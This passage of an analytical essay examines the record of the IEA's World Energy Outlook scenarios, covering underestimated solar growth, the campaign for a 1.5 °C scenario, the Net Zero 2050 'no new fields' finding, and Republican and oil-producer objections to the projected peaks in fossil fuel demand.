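In the WEO-2015 example, the projected growth from 180 to 554 GW is 1.6 doublings, enough to cut costs by 30–37%. Panels that much cheaper should sell in larger numbers without any new policy, yet the projected additions stayed low. Actual capacity doubled four times, which at the same learning rates implies a cost reduction of 59–69%. Falling costs and rising sales reinforced each other, and a model that holds additions down misses most of that effect.

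It is less certain why the IEA's model kept its solar projections low. Koomey guesses that the modellers had capped the share of wind and solar power to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on them. He had helped to find such caps in a US government model in the 1990s, but he offers no direct evidence of them in the IEA's. Financing costs are a better documented cause. In WEO-2020 the agency changed its assumptions about the cost of borrowing for wind and solar projects. This change, which did not depend on any new law, significantly boosted its renewables outlook, as Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reported.

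### Two further tests of the defence

The IEA also publishes medium-term market reports on renewables. These contain real forecasts, and they were low too, which suggests that the policy rule was not the only reason the WEO's figures were low. PV Tech argued in *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* that the agency's market forecasts had seriously understated yearly installations and ought to carry a warning. In 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth in 2021 and 2022 by another 25%. Governments can't change much in so short a time, so new policy is a poor explanation for underestimating growth over that period.

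The other test uses scenarios in which the modellers can assume policy as strong as they like. In June 2015 the IEA published a Bridge Scenario, meant to show what governments could do for the climate over the next decade or two, and Renew Economy immediately argued that its figures for renewables were also too low. The agency's net zero scenario (NZE) is a clearer case. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report in pv magazine that solar additions in the 2022 version peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040.

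The world was already close to that peak in 2025, and whether it passed the peak depends on the count. IEA PVPS counted 690 GW of new capacity that year. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*, and the IEA itself counted 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The counts differ partly because, as de l’Epine notes, some statistics use the direct-current rating of the panels and others use the usually lower alternating-current rating of the equipment that feeds the grid. The IEA's count is probably the fairest to compare with an IEA scenario, and its figure for 2025 is only 8% below a peak that the modellers had placed fifteen years later.

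By 2025, governments had not adopted anything like the policies in the NZE. Its modellers were also free to reach net zero with less solar power and more of something else. But they would probably not have chosen so little solar if they had expected panels to become this cheap this quickly. The WEO isn't a forecast, as its defenders say, but that explains only a small part of why its solar projections were so low.

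### Whether the errors ran one way

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed every edition of the WEO from 1993 to 2022. They found that its projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, while those for wind and especially solar power had been far too low. Solar power was still so small that the IEA could have left it out and still come close on the total. Solar panels generated about 2,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, while the world's primary energy use, which counts fuels before power stations burn them, was already about 155,000 TWh in 2012.

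Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney looked at the editions from 2000 to 2020 and found that the IEA had projected too large a role for fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it), and too small a role for renewables. It left out offshore wind farms until they were already supplying a significant amount of electricity.

For individual fossil fuels, the record is more mixed than Teske's verdict suggests. Editions from 1999 to 2007 projected that the world would use 115 to 121 million barrels of oil per day (mb/d) in 2030, according to an unsigned compilation, *IEA World Energy Outlook*. That range fits the figures that came up in the 2009 dispute. Demand was about 105 mb/d in 2025, so those projections will probably prove too high. The projection in WEO-2010's New Policies Scenario turned out too low. Oil producers and US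 Republicans later accused the agency of projecting too little oil.

Coal use has also exceeded the agency's expectations. Carbon Brief's headline on WEO-2018 was that global coal use might have peaked. But coal, oil and gas consumption all reached record highs in 2024, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, and coal demand had grown 50% faster than gas demand since 2019.

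| Projection | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy demand, editions of 1993–2022 | Largely as projected | Small |
| Solar capacity of 180 GW in 2024, WEO-2010 | About 2,270 GW | Far too low |
| Oil demand of 115–121 mb/d in 2030, editions of 1999–2007 | About 105 mb/d in 2025 | Probably too high |
| Oil and biofuel demand of 103 mb/d in 2035, WEO-2010 | About 105 mb/d in 2025 | Too low |
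| A possible peak in coal use, WEO-2018 | Record coal use in 2024 | Too low |
| Nuclear power and carbon capture, editions of 2000–2020 | Less than projected | Too high |

Teske sees signs of a consistent bias in the WEO towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. He told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Like the anonymous official's claims in 2009, this is hearsay about pressure that outsiders can't check. Fell told DW that the IEA acts on behalf of the OECD governments that oversee it. A bias towards fossil fuels would explain the early oil projections, but not the later oil and coal projections, which were too low.

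The agency's reliance on government plans may explain more of the low solar projections than political pressure does. Governments announce nuclear plants and carbon capture projects that run late or never open, so a modeller who takes the announcements seriously will project too much of both. The same modeller will project too little solar, because households and companies buy panels without waiting for a national plan.

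Fell also told DW that the scenarios were probably "a major culprit" in the world's failure to focus on renewables over the previous ten to twenty years. Yearly solar additions grew at least twelvefold in the decade after WEO-2015 projected that they would fall, so the projections did not stop the boom. They may have delayed it where officials or lenders were guided by them, but Fell's claim is hard to assess without examples of such decisions.

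### The solar figures since 2024

By 2024 the IEA was projecting far more solar power. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) shows from the agency's data that, in WEO-2024, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and solar becomes the world's largest source of electricity by 2033.

The level of the IEA's solar projections has changed more than their shape. In WEO-2025, additions to 2035 average 540 GW a year in the CPS and 650 GW in the other main exploratory scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. These averages are about a tenth below and 7% above the 605 GW that the IEA counted for 2025. Both projections would look like the earlier ones on Hoekstra's chart. WEO-2026, published on 19 November, probably keeps to the same range, since Evans reports that its main scenarios changed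 little.

The agency's solar forecasts have also levelled off. In October 2025 it expected about 3.6 TW of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030, after cutting its forecast for all renewables by 5%, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). A year later it expected 3.6 TW between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). If both periods include their first and last years, both forecasts average 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the IEA says the world installed in 2025.

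This time the agency's projection of flat additions has some outside support. SolarPower Europe, which has reason to be optimistic, expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026. It also expects total capacity to pass 6.6 TW by 2030, whereas adding 600 GW a year to the 2.96 TW at the end of 2025 gives about 6 TW. Differences in counting could explain some of that gap of about a tenth. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect much faster growth, with additions reaching 1 TW a year between 2025 and 2030 and possibly 3 TW a year during the 2030s. De l'Epine thinks the world can't reach even 1 TW a year until other markets develop, such as those in Africa and Latin America.

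## The campaign for a 1.5 °C scenario and the removal of current policies, 2018–2021

Solar researchers complained that the numbers in the IEA's central scenario were wrong. From 2018 a coalition of climate campaigners, investors and scientists objected to making that scenario central, regardless of its numbers. They wanted the agency to build the WEO around a scenario that limited warming to 1.5 °C. The IEA published a full 1.5 °C scenario in 2021. By then it had also dropped the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), which the campaigners had hardly mentioned.

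### Oil Change International's case

*Off Track* (Muttitt, 2018), a report for the campaign group Oil Change International, compared the IEA's scenarios with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments had promised in the agreement to hold warming "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C, and all 30 countries that then belonged to the IEA had signed it. Yet the New Policies Scenario, which led to about 2.7 °C by the agency's own estimate, took up roughly 80% of the narrative in WEO-2017 and nearly all of the press release. The agency's climate scenario, the Sustainable Development Scenario (SDS), received the next most coverage, but far less.

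The IEA usually responded that the New Policies Scenario wasn't a forecast. Muttitt replied that the agency knew how people used it and encouraged that use, for instance by calling it "our main scenario".

Muttitt called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. The argument depends on the fact that most of a fossil fuel project's cost comes before production starts. Shell's planned Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea needed a gas price of about $5.70 per thousand cubic feet to be worth building, but only about $3.00 to be worth running once built. A company that expects high demand, and so high prices, builds the field. If wind and solar power then push the price down to $4, the field keeps producing, although nobody would have built it at that price. A projection of high demand can therefore help to keep demand high by encouraging companies to invest in supply that later sells cheaply.

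Muttitt named specific decisions that had drawn on the WEO, whereas Hans-Josef Fell had blamed it for delaying renewables without giving examples. When the Indian company Adani applied to open the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, its expert witness relied on the New Policies Scenario's figures for Chinese and Indian coal demand. The Queensland Land Court accepted the IEA as a credible source and recommended approval, and the government approved the mine. Canada's National Energy Board used the same scenario to judge how much the country would gain from a pipeline that could carry oil towards Asia. The US agency that leases offshore drilling areas cited the WEO, along with American government projections, to justify a programme that included the Alaskan Arctic.

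These cases show that officials publicly relied on the scenario, which most critics of the WEO have not shown, but the officials might have made the same decisions without it. A favourable projection also didn't guarantee that a project would go ahead. Shell gave up drilling off Alaska after poor test results, public opposition and a revolt by its investors, and in 2018 Adani was still struggling to raise money for its mine.

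Muttitt wanted the IEA to make its climate scenario the central one and to bring it into line with the Paris goals. The New Policies Scenario would remain as a secondary scenario, to show how far current plans fell short. Muttitt set the Current Policies Scenario aside in the report but did not ask for its removal.

### The open letters

On 2 April 2019 a group of investors, business leaders, academics and campaigners took up these demands in a letter to Fatih Birol and the chair of the IEA's governing board. Signatories included Oliver Bäte, head of the insurer Allianz, the Indian industrialist Anand Mahindra and the climate scientist James Hansen, according to Climate Home News' *Global energy agency asked to stop normalising dangerous climate change*. McKinnon (2019) counted over 40 signatories in *Business leaders, investors, and experts to IEA*, Rowell (2019) reported about 50 a few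 days later in *IEA defends its energy forecasts*, and the usual figure is 60.

The think tank Carbon Tracker, which signed the letter, published the two requests in full. The signatories wanted the IEA to present the New Policies Scenario as business as usual and give it a name that "more clearly communicates its shortfall". They also wanted a new version of the SDS with a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. It would run beyond 2040, assume cautious use of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and become the "central reference" of the WEO. This was stricter than *Off Track*, in which Muttitt had proposed one scenario with a 50% chance of 1.5 °C and another for 2 °C.

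The investors wanted a 1.5 °C scenario partly because they could not use the WEO to find out which assets would lose value if warming were limited to that level. Shareholders had begun asking oil and mining companies how they would fare if governments acted on climate change, and the companies often answered with the IEA's climate scenarios, a practice Muttitt called "a stress test with no stress". Shell said that the 450 Scenario, the predecessor of the SDS, would on the whole be better for it than its own outlook. ExxonMobil pointed out that the SDS still required almost $14 trillion of investment in oil and gas by 2040.

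An IEA spokesperson told Climate Home News that the New Policies Scenario was not an outcome the agency wanted, and that it had consistently used the scenario to show that governments needed to do more. This is a fair account of the agency's intentions, but Muttitt's complaint was about the officials and investors who used the WEO because they needed a projection.

WEO-2019, published on 13 November, renamed the New Policies Scenario the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS). It also extended the SDS from 2040 to 2050 and added a short discussion of 1.5 °C. In *The IEA and WEO 2019*, Trout (2019) put this discussion at roughly seven of more than 600 pages, with nothing in the data tables. The new name met only half of the April request, because it removed the suggestion of new ambition without indicating that the policies fall short of any goal.

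The campaigners wrote again five days later. Carrier Management (2019), an insurance trade magazine that carried the Reuters report, counted 65 signatories. They included Allianz, Zurich Insurance, Unilever, IKEA and the Danish utility Ørsted, as well as Christiana Figueres, the former head of the UN's climate secretariat, and Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief. IPE (2019), a pensions magazine, counted 64 and listed several Nordic pension funds among them. The signatories welcomed the "minor improvements" and asked for an SDS that reached net zero emissions by 2050 instead of 2070 and limited warming to 1.5 °C instead of 1.8 °C. They still wanted it to be the central reference, but this time they asked for a "reasonable probability" of success without specifying a number.

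In the text reproduced in World Ports' *Investors criticize IEA for lack of climate ambitions* (2019), the signatories accepted the premise of the IEA's usual defence, that it did not intend to set policy or guide investment, but argued that a publication with so much influence carries more responsibility than one that is "merely descriptive". Birol told Reuters he was "very, very happy" with the comments, though he and his colleagues had said earlier that month that much of the criticism came from misunderstanding what the scenarios were for.

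In May 2020, more than 60 signatories, including an investors' group whose members managed €30 trillion, sent the agency another letter, according to Hart Energy. They wanted it to align its forthcoming advice on recovering from the pandemic with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

### Whether the SDS already met the Paris goals

Birol's main reply to the campaign was that the WEO already contained what campaigners were asking for. His published answer to the April 2019 letter, *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, describes the SDS as "fully aligned" with the Paris Agreement. But about a year earlier, he had confirmed to Oil Change International that the SDS's climate targets were "fully in line" with the old 450 Scenario, and said that meeting the Paris goals would take "a huge, exceptional transformation" of the energy system. The 450 Scenario was built to give a 50%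 chance of staying below 2 °C. Trout found that emissions in the 2019 SDS were not much lower by 2040 than in the last 450 Scenario.

The IEA set out its case more carefully in *What would it take to limit the global temperature rise to 1.5°C?* (2019). In the SDS, energy-related emissions fall below 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 and reach net zero by 2070. If they then stay at zero, the world has a 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.8 °C, or about a 50% chance of keeping it to 1.65 °C.

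One way to check both sides' claims is to use a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of staying within a temperature limit. Muttitt took the budgets that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had published a few years before, and subtracted 180 billion tonnes for emissions from outside the energy sector, such as those from deforestation. In October 2018, six months after *Off Track* appeared, the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C with much larger budgets.

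| Room for energy emissions from 2018, in billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Budgets Muttitt used | IPCC budgets of October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C | 310 − 180 = 130 | 580 − 180 = 400 |
| 66% chance of staying within 2 °C | 760 − 180 = 580 | 1,170 − 180 = 990 |

In the version of the SDS that Muttitt examined, the energy sector emits 580 billion tonnes between 2018 and 2040. If emissions then fall steadily from about 18 billion tonnes a year in 2040 to 10 billion in 2050 and zero in 2070, they add another 240 billion, for a total of about 820 billion, well over both of Muttitt's limits. Under the newer budgets, the SDS fits well within the 2 °C limit, which supports the agency's claim of 1.8 °C, but its emissions are about twice the 1.5 °C budget.

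The IEA could reasonably say that its Sustainable Development Scenario (SDS) met the Paris Agreement's promise to stay "well below" 2 °C. It argued that the SDS would also have a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but only if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted after the scenario ended. It noted that 88 of the 90 scenarios in the IPCC's report involved net removal of this kind, mostly on a larger scale.

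Trout looked at what that would mean in practice. The agency's own sketch in WEO-2019 had the world removing a net 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100. The leading method at the time was to grow crops or trees, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. One scientific estimate was that removing 12 billion tonnes a year in this way would take between 25% and 46% of the world's cropland. Muttitt cites the same researchers for an area of up to 700 million hectares, twice the size of India. (Muttitt gives the amount removed as 3.3 billion tonnes, which appears to be the weight of the carbon alone.)

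Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist and IPCC lead author who also signed the letters, told Climate Home News that the SDS would either take the world past 1.5 °C or depend on large removals of carbon dioxide in the far future, and that neither was compatible with sustainable development. The SDS used only 0.25 billion tonnes of removal in 2050, and the IEA wrote that modellers had good reason not to rely on early-stage technologies, but its claim that the scenario could meet 1.5 °C depended on large removals later.

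Birol also wrote that the emissions in the SDS in 2040 were "well within" the range of scenarios that end the century below 1.5 °C. This is weak support, because the range includes scenarios in which warming passes 1.5 °C and is later brought back down by removing carbon dioxide from the air. By 2050, emissions in the SDS were higher than in all four of the pathways the IPCC had picked to illustrate the choices, including one with very high removals.

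### What changed in WEO-2020

In October 2020 the agency added a Net Zero Emissions by 2050 case (NZE2050) to the WEO. In the foreword to *World Energy Outlook 2020*, Birol wrote that he and the two lead authors, Laura Cozzi and Tim Gould, had agreed at the beginning of the year that it was time to "deepen and extend" the agency's analysis of net zero emissions. He called the growing number of countries and companies with net zero commitments "a profoundly important development".

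The NZE2050 gave the campaigners much of the technical content they had asked for. It offered a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C without large net CO2 removal. Emissions from energy and industry had to fall to about 20 billion tonnes in 2030, 6.6 billion less than in the SDS. In *Solar is now ‘cheapest electricity in history’, confirms IEA*, Evans (2020) reports that more than half of new cars would be electric by 2030. Changes in behaviour, such as flying less and working from home, would provide nearly a third of the cuts beyond the SDS. Annual solar additions would reach nearly 500 GW by 2030, a level that actual additions had already passed by 2025.

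It was still not a full scenario, because the detailed modelling stopped at 2030 and the agency did not publish the regional and sectoral data it provided for STEPS and the SDS. Rogelj called the omission "bizarre". Without those data, an investor could not run the stress test requested in the letters. STEPS remained the main scenario, although Evans found that the SDS appeared earlier and more often in the text than in previous editions.

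In the same edition the IEA left out the CPS, which had been the WEO's baseline under one name or another for two decades. The agency gave its reason in a sentence: it was "difficult to imagine this 'business as-usual' approach prevailing in today's circumstances". Those circumstances were the pandemic, which had cut world energy demand by an estimated 5% in 2020 and led governments to plan huge spending on recovery. (The agency returned to its reasons in 2025, when it brought the scenario back.)

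This explanation is weak, because although the pandemic was a good reason to expect new government policies, it was temporary, and the CPS stayed out for five editions. The agency also applied a test of plausibility that it did not apply elsewhere. In its frequently asked questions about WEO-2020, it described the "unprecedented mobilisation" that the NZE2050 would require and concluded that this was "clearly not happening". A normative scenario does not have to be likely, but if exploratory scenarios aren't forecasts either, they could also be useful even when nobody expects them to come true. Some readers might want to know what would happen if governments stopped passing energy laws, just as others might want to know what net zero requires.

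The omission also left STEPS, previously the middle scenario, with the highest fossil fuel use in the WEO. The other three pathways that year were the SDS, the NZE2050 and a Delayed Recovery Scenario, in which the pandemic lasts longer and the world economy is almost 10% smaller in 2040. Readers who thought governments would do less than they had announced no longer had a scenario to consult. The agency insisted in its answers to readers that STEPS did not show "business as usual", but without the CPS, STEPS was the closest scenario to that in the report.

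### What moved the agency

The IEA explained the NZE2050 by pointing to government policy. By late 2019 at least 65 countries, regions and cities, including the European Union, had set or were considering long-term net zero targets, but together they accounted for less than 13% of energy-related emissions. China announced its target of carbon neutrality by 2060 only in September 2020, after Birol and the lead authors had made their decision. The existing targets didn't require a new scenario, because the SDS already included them and assumed every country would meet them. The IEA acknowledged this, and said it had added the NZE2050 because "increasingly attention is turning" to what net zero in 2050 would mean for the whole world.

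The campaign had helped to direct that attention. The signatories of its letters had asked for net zero by 2050, a reasonable chance of 1.5 °C and little reliance on carbon removal, and the NZE2050 met all three requests. Birol's decision also came within a couple of months of the November letter. But the IPCC's special report had already made the same date and temperature standard among climate scientists, and it influenced both the campaigners and the agency. The match is therefore good evidence that the IEA was responding to the debate, but weaker evidence that it was responding to the letters.

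Governments mattered more in the next step, from a ten-year case to a full scenario. Bloomberg's *The World's Most Influential Energy Model Needs a Climate Update* reported in May 2020 that critics thought the agency was slow because Birol answers to its member countries' energy ministers, and that it was unlikely to act unless they asked. One member, Britain, was to host the COP26 climate conference in 2021, and its COP26 presidency requested the study that became the agency's net zero report. In January 2021 the IEA announced plans to publish a "comprehensive roadmap", which Climate Action Network's *Letter to IEA Director* (2021), written for more than 1,500 environmental organisations, called "very welcome".

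The request and the campaign were partly connected. Nigel Topping, the climate action champion for COP26, had signed the letter of May 2020. Two years before that, as head of a business coalition, Topping had told Muttitt that the IEA's central scenario had a "magnetic pull" on decisions. Campaigners had spent two years persuading investors and officials that the WEO lacked a proper 1.5 °C scenario, so the IEA was an obvious organization to ask when the COP26 hosts wanted to know what 1.5 °C would require.

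Most likely, the campaign put the scenario on the agenda and shaped its contents, while the request from the COP26 presidency gave the agency political cover to produce it in full. Neither explains why the agency dropped the CPS. The campaign's published demands did not include its removal, and the only reason the agency gave at the time was the pandemic.

The campaigners' second demand was still unmet while the roadmap was under way. Oil Change International (2021) complained in March that Birol had promised a full 1.5 °C scenario but had not yet agreed to include it in that year's WEO, "let alone" to make it central. The agency included the NZE as a full scenario alongside STEPS from WEO-2021 onward.

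### The finding on new oil and gas fields

*Net Zero by 2050*, which the IEA published on 18 May 2021, became famous for a pathway in which companies approve no new oil and gas fields beyond those already committed as of 2021, and the world needs no new coal mines or extensions of existing ones. The United States tried to have this scenario, the NZE, deleted in 2026.

The finding follows from simple arithmetic about oil. In the NZE, world demand falls from about 90 mb/d in 2020 to 24 mb/d in 2050, which is an average decline of about 4.3% a year:

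90 × (1 − 0.043)³⁰ ≈ 24 mb/d.

The IEA estimated that output from fields already in production would also fall, by about 4.5% a year if companies kept investing in them and by more than 8% a year if they stopped. With continued investment, supply would therefore shrink at nearly the same pace as demand, and fields that companies had approved before the report would fill the small gap.

This calculation depends on two conditions. The first is that demand falls by three-quarters because governments do everything else in the scenario. If demand stayed level while output from existing fields fell by 4.5% a year, the world would lose more than a third of that supply in ten years and would have to replace it or pay much higher prices. The second is that companies keep investing in their existing fields, so the finding did not mean that all investment in oil and gas should end. The finding applied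 to the world as a whole, and the agency did not work out what it would mean for a particular country's next licence.

Even on these terms, it was less surprising than the headlines suggested. WEO-2019 had already noted that, if warming were limited to 1.5 °C without large-scale carbon removal, oil demand would follow a path "closer to the decline in supply from fields already producing today". Trout had immediately concluded that 1.5 °C was consistent with ending the expansion of oil extraction.

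Birol stated the finding more strongly on the day of publication, telling The Guardian that if governments were serious about the climate crisis, "there can be no new investments in oil, gas and coal, from now". His statement kept the first condition but dropped the second. Campaigners then quoted the finding to oppose individual projects, often saying simply that the world needed no new fields. Oil Change International had held that position since 2016, when its report *The Sky's Limit* compared developed reserves with carbon budgets, and Muttitt repeated in 2018 that the industry "must stop opening new fields and mines". In 2021 campaigners could attribute this position to an agency that rich countries had founded to protect their oil supplies.

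Some lenders also based rules on the IEA's pathway. HSBC, one of Europe's largest banks, announced in December 2022 that it would stop financing new oil and gas fields that received final approval after 2021, which closely matches the pathway's cut-off. The bank could enforce this rule even if world demand did not fall as the scenario required. The rule was limited, however, because HSBC continued lending to energy companies for general purposes.

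Oil companies had for years used the agency's scenarios the way campaigners used the NZE, and both tended to leave out the conditions. ExxonMobil cited the trillions of dollars of oil and gas investment in the SDS as if the world needed it, though the figure came from one conditional pathway. Norway's energy minister had cited the SDS to justify continued oil production, according to Trout.

Two weeks after the report came out, Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, dismissed it as a sequel to the film *La La Land* and asked why he should take it seriously. The kingdom had reason to dislike the report, because oil producers lose much of their income in the NZE. The OPEC countries' share of the oil market rises from about 37% to 52% because their oil is cheap to produce, but the market shrinks so much that producer economies' income from oil and gas per person falls by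 about three-quarters by the 2030s. This finding depends on a collapse in demand, so the minister's joke was aimed at the right assumption, though he offered no rival estimate.

Australia, a large exporter of coal and gas, mostly continued as before. In the week of the report, its government committed up to A$600 million to a new gas-fired power station in New South Wales. This did not directly contradict the finding, since a power station isn't a gas field, but it showed how little the government felt bound by the pathway. The country's oil and gas lobby objected more specifically that the IEA had left too little room for carbon removal and for offsets from outside the energy sector, either of which would allow companies to develop more fields. The agency had deliberately restricted both. In 2019 campaigners had criticized it for using large removals later in the century to bring the SDS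 down to 1.5 °C, and the gas industry now wanted it to allow more of them.

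## Peak-demand projections and the objections of oil producers and US Republicans, 2021–2024

Oil producers could dismiss the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) because its modellers had fixed the outcome in advance. This objection did not apply to the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), which has no climate target. In October 2022, the IEA's World Energy Outlook showed coal, oil and gas use each reaching a peak or plateau in STEPS. In the next edition, all three peaks came before 2030. Oil exporters disputed these projections, and Republicans in the US Congress began a campaign against the agency's scenarios. The Trump administration later took up the campaign.

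### How STEPS came to show a peak

| Edition | Result in STEPS | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Coal never regains its pre-pandemic level, oil flattens in the 2030s, gas grows by 30% by 2040 | The pandemic, cheap solar power |
| 2021 | The three fuels together level off from the late 2020s, gas still grows by about 20% by 2050 | Climate policies, cheaper clean technology |
| 2022 | Coal declines within a few years, gas levels off by 2030, oil levels off in the mid-2030s | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, new subsidies, electric cars |
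| 2023 | All three peak before 2030 | Electric cars, slower growth in China |
| 2024 | All three still peak by 2030, but from higher levels of coal and gas | Continued growth in clean energy, stronger energy demand |

Energy Voice noted in 2020 that the agency had long resisted predicting a peak in oil demand. WEO-2021 became known for a peak in fossil fuel use by 2025, a result from the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS), in which governments keep all their climate promises. *Fossil fuel use ‘will peak by 2025’ if countries meet climate pledges* (Evans, 2021) reports that in STEPS, fossil fuel use soon levelled off and then barely declined.

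Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 affected the IEA's projections for gas the most. Russia cut its gas supplies to Europe, and prices reached record levels. The IEA's modellers expected buyers to respond with more renewables, heat pumps and better insulation. Evans (2022), in *Russia’s war means fossil fuels will peak within five years, IEA says*, calculated that projected growth in gas demand to 2050 had fallen from 20% to 2% in a single year. The projections for oil changed less, and the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2022* (2022) projected that demand would rise until the mid-2030s.

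The IEA then projected an earlier peak in oil demand because of electric cars and China. Its *World Energy Outlook 2023* (2023) projected that half of new cars in the United States would be electric in 2030, compared with 12% in the 2021 edition. The agency attributed most of the increase to the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US law that subsidized clean energy. China had accounted for almost two-thirds of the growth in world oil use over the previous ten years, and the agency now assumed that the Chinese economy would grow by just under 4% a year.

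Projected oil demand for 2030 changed much less than the headlines suggested. S&P Global reported that in WEO-2020, which projected no peak, demand stabilized at just over 103 mb/d in 2030. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, puts the peak in the 2025 version of STEPS at about 102 mb/d around 2030, and Evans found that demand in 2030 was similar in the 2024 version. The editions therefore differ mostly in what they project after 2030.

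The year of a peak is a fragile result, because demand is nearly flat around the top of the curve. Suppose that oil demand is growing by 1 mb/d a year and that this growth shrinks by 0.15 mb/d each year. Demand then peaks after

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 years,

about 3.3 mb/d above where it started. If growth shrinks by only 0.10 mb/d each year, the peak comes after ten years, yet demand in year seven is just 1.2 mb/d higher than in the first case. The IEA tested a change of exactly this size. In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024), the world uses an extra 1.2 mb/d in 2030 if electric cars stay below 40% of sales instead of approaching 50%. The agency wrote that demand would still visibly flatten, which is fair, but an error that small can move the peak by several years.

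### How the condition dropped out

The IEA wrote in WEO-2023 that the three peaks occur "in the STEPS", but the heading above that text reads "We are on track to see all fossil fuels peak before 2030". A reader who saw only the heading would take it as a forecast.

Birol went further in interviews. In October 2023 he said that, with oil and gas demand due to peak before 2030, investing in new oil and gas "could be a risky business" even if governments adopted no new climate policies. The staff of the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources quote and rightly criticize this remark. It makes sense as advice to investors only if they should expect STEPS to happen. It also misdescribes STEPS, which counts some planned policies. The agency was milder in WEO-2023, which said that companies would still need to invest in fossil fuels, but that the end of growth "undercuts the rationale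 for any increase in spending".

Other organizations then repeated the result without the condition. Greenpeace wrote that the 2024 edition affirmed that demand for oil, gas and coal was "on track to peak" by the end of the decade. The *Investor Bulletin* of ACCR, an Australian shareholder advocacy group, said that all three fuels would enter "terminal decline" before 2030 in all IEA scenarios. This overstated the decline even in STEPS, in which oil and gas demand stays high after the peak.

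Readers on both sides of the dispute also misidentified the scenario behind the projected peaks. Climate Analytics (2024), a climate research institute, attributed them to the IEA's "current policies scenario", which the agency had not published for five years. The Institute for Energy Research blamed the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS).

### What the critics objected to

OPEC projected that demand for fossil fuels would keep growing until 2045, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP ramps up scrutiny of IEA over renewable energy forecasts*. In the 2024 version of STEPS, an oil price of $75–80 a barrel depends on OPEC and its allies holding back even more production, when spare capacity had already reached a record of around 6 mb/d. This gives OPEC a strong incentive to project growth, so its outlook is weak evidence on its own.

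The Republicans' campaign began with a letter to Birol on 21 March 2024 from Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republicans on the two energy committees in Congress. They accused the agency of discouraging investment in oil, gas and coal, and asked why it had stopped publishing the Current Policies Scenario (CPS). The full text is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *International Energy Agency has Abandoned its Energy Security Mission* (2024).

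Their immediate grievance was the Biden administration's pause on LNG export approvals. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary and a former deputy to Birol, had used the IEA's gas projections to defend the pause at a Senate hearing. When senators asked about other projections, in which gas demand kept growing, Turk replied that those scenarios were "not on track for where we need to be" to meet climate goals. The lawmakers were right to object, but the mistake was Turk's, not the IEA's. Missing a climate goal doesn't make a future less likely, so it is a bad reason to reject a demand projection. It is also no reason to prefer STEPS, which itself leads to 2.4 °C of warming.

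Birol replied on 5 April. Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024) reports that he stood by the projected peaks, repeated that no scenario was a forecast, and said the agency had always warned readers not to assume that stated policies would be carried out. He also argued that the CPS had never been neutral, because it left out policies that governments had said they would enact. Barrasso answered that politicians' promises were no substitute for laws. House Republicans separately asked about American funding and the Energy Department's work with the agency. The Washington Examiner's *House Republican discontent with IEA bubbles over* describes a later letter in which they complained that Birol had declined to appear before them, and hinted that funding could depend on his cooperation.

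Barrasso's staff published their longer report that December. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso Issues Report on the International Energy Agency* (2024) lists the report's main demands: that the IEA restore a "business as usual" reference case, state clearly that it does not endorse ending investment in fossil fuels, and make its data free. The staff did not ask the agency to drop STEPS. A month later, the National Center for Energy Analytics published a critique of the oil scenarios in WEO-2024, in which it counted 23 "flawed assumptions".

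These critics conflated three claims that need different evidence: that the assumptions in STEPS were wrong, that the WEO no longer had a neutral baseline, and that publishing the projections discouraged investment.

### Whether the assumptions were wrong

The critics' best evidence concerns gas. Barrasso and McMorris Rodgers compared STEPS with the reference cases of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a Japanese research institute, BP, ExxonMobil and OPEC. Gas demand grew by about 20% to 47% between 2020 and 2050 in those cases, compared with 4% in STEPS. Some of this gap may come from different rules about which policies to count. But the Senate staff also compared STEPS with a BP case whose policy rules are more similar, and gas demand still rises by 7% during the 2030s in that case, while it falls by 1% in STEPS.

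According to the letter, other forecasters also expected gas demand outside the United States to grow by 30% to 55% by 2050. The growth projected in STEPS was 38% in WEO-2021 but had fallen to 15% by the time of the letter. The IEA's projection fell below the others' range after the invasion of Ukraine, when the agency decided that the crisis would do lasting damage to demand for gas.

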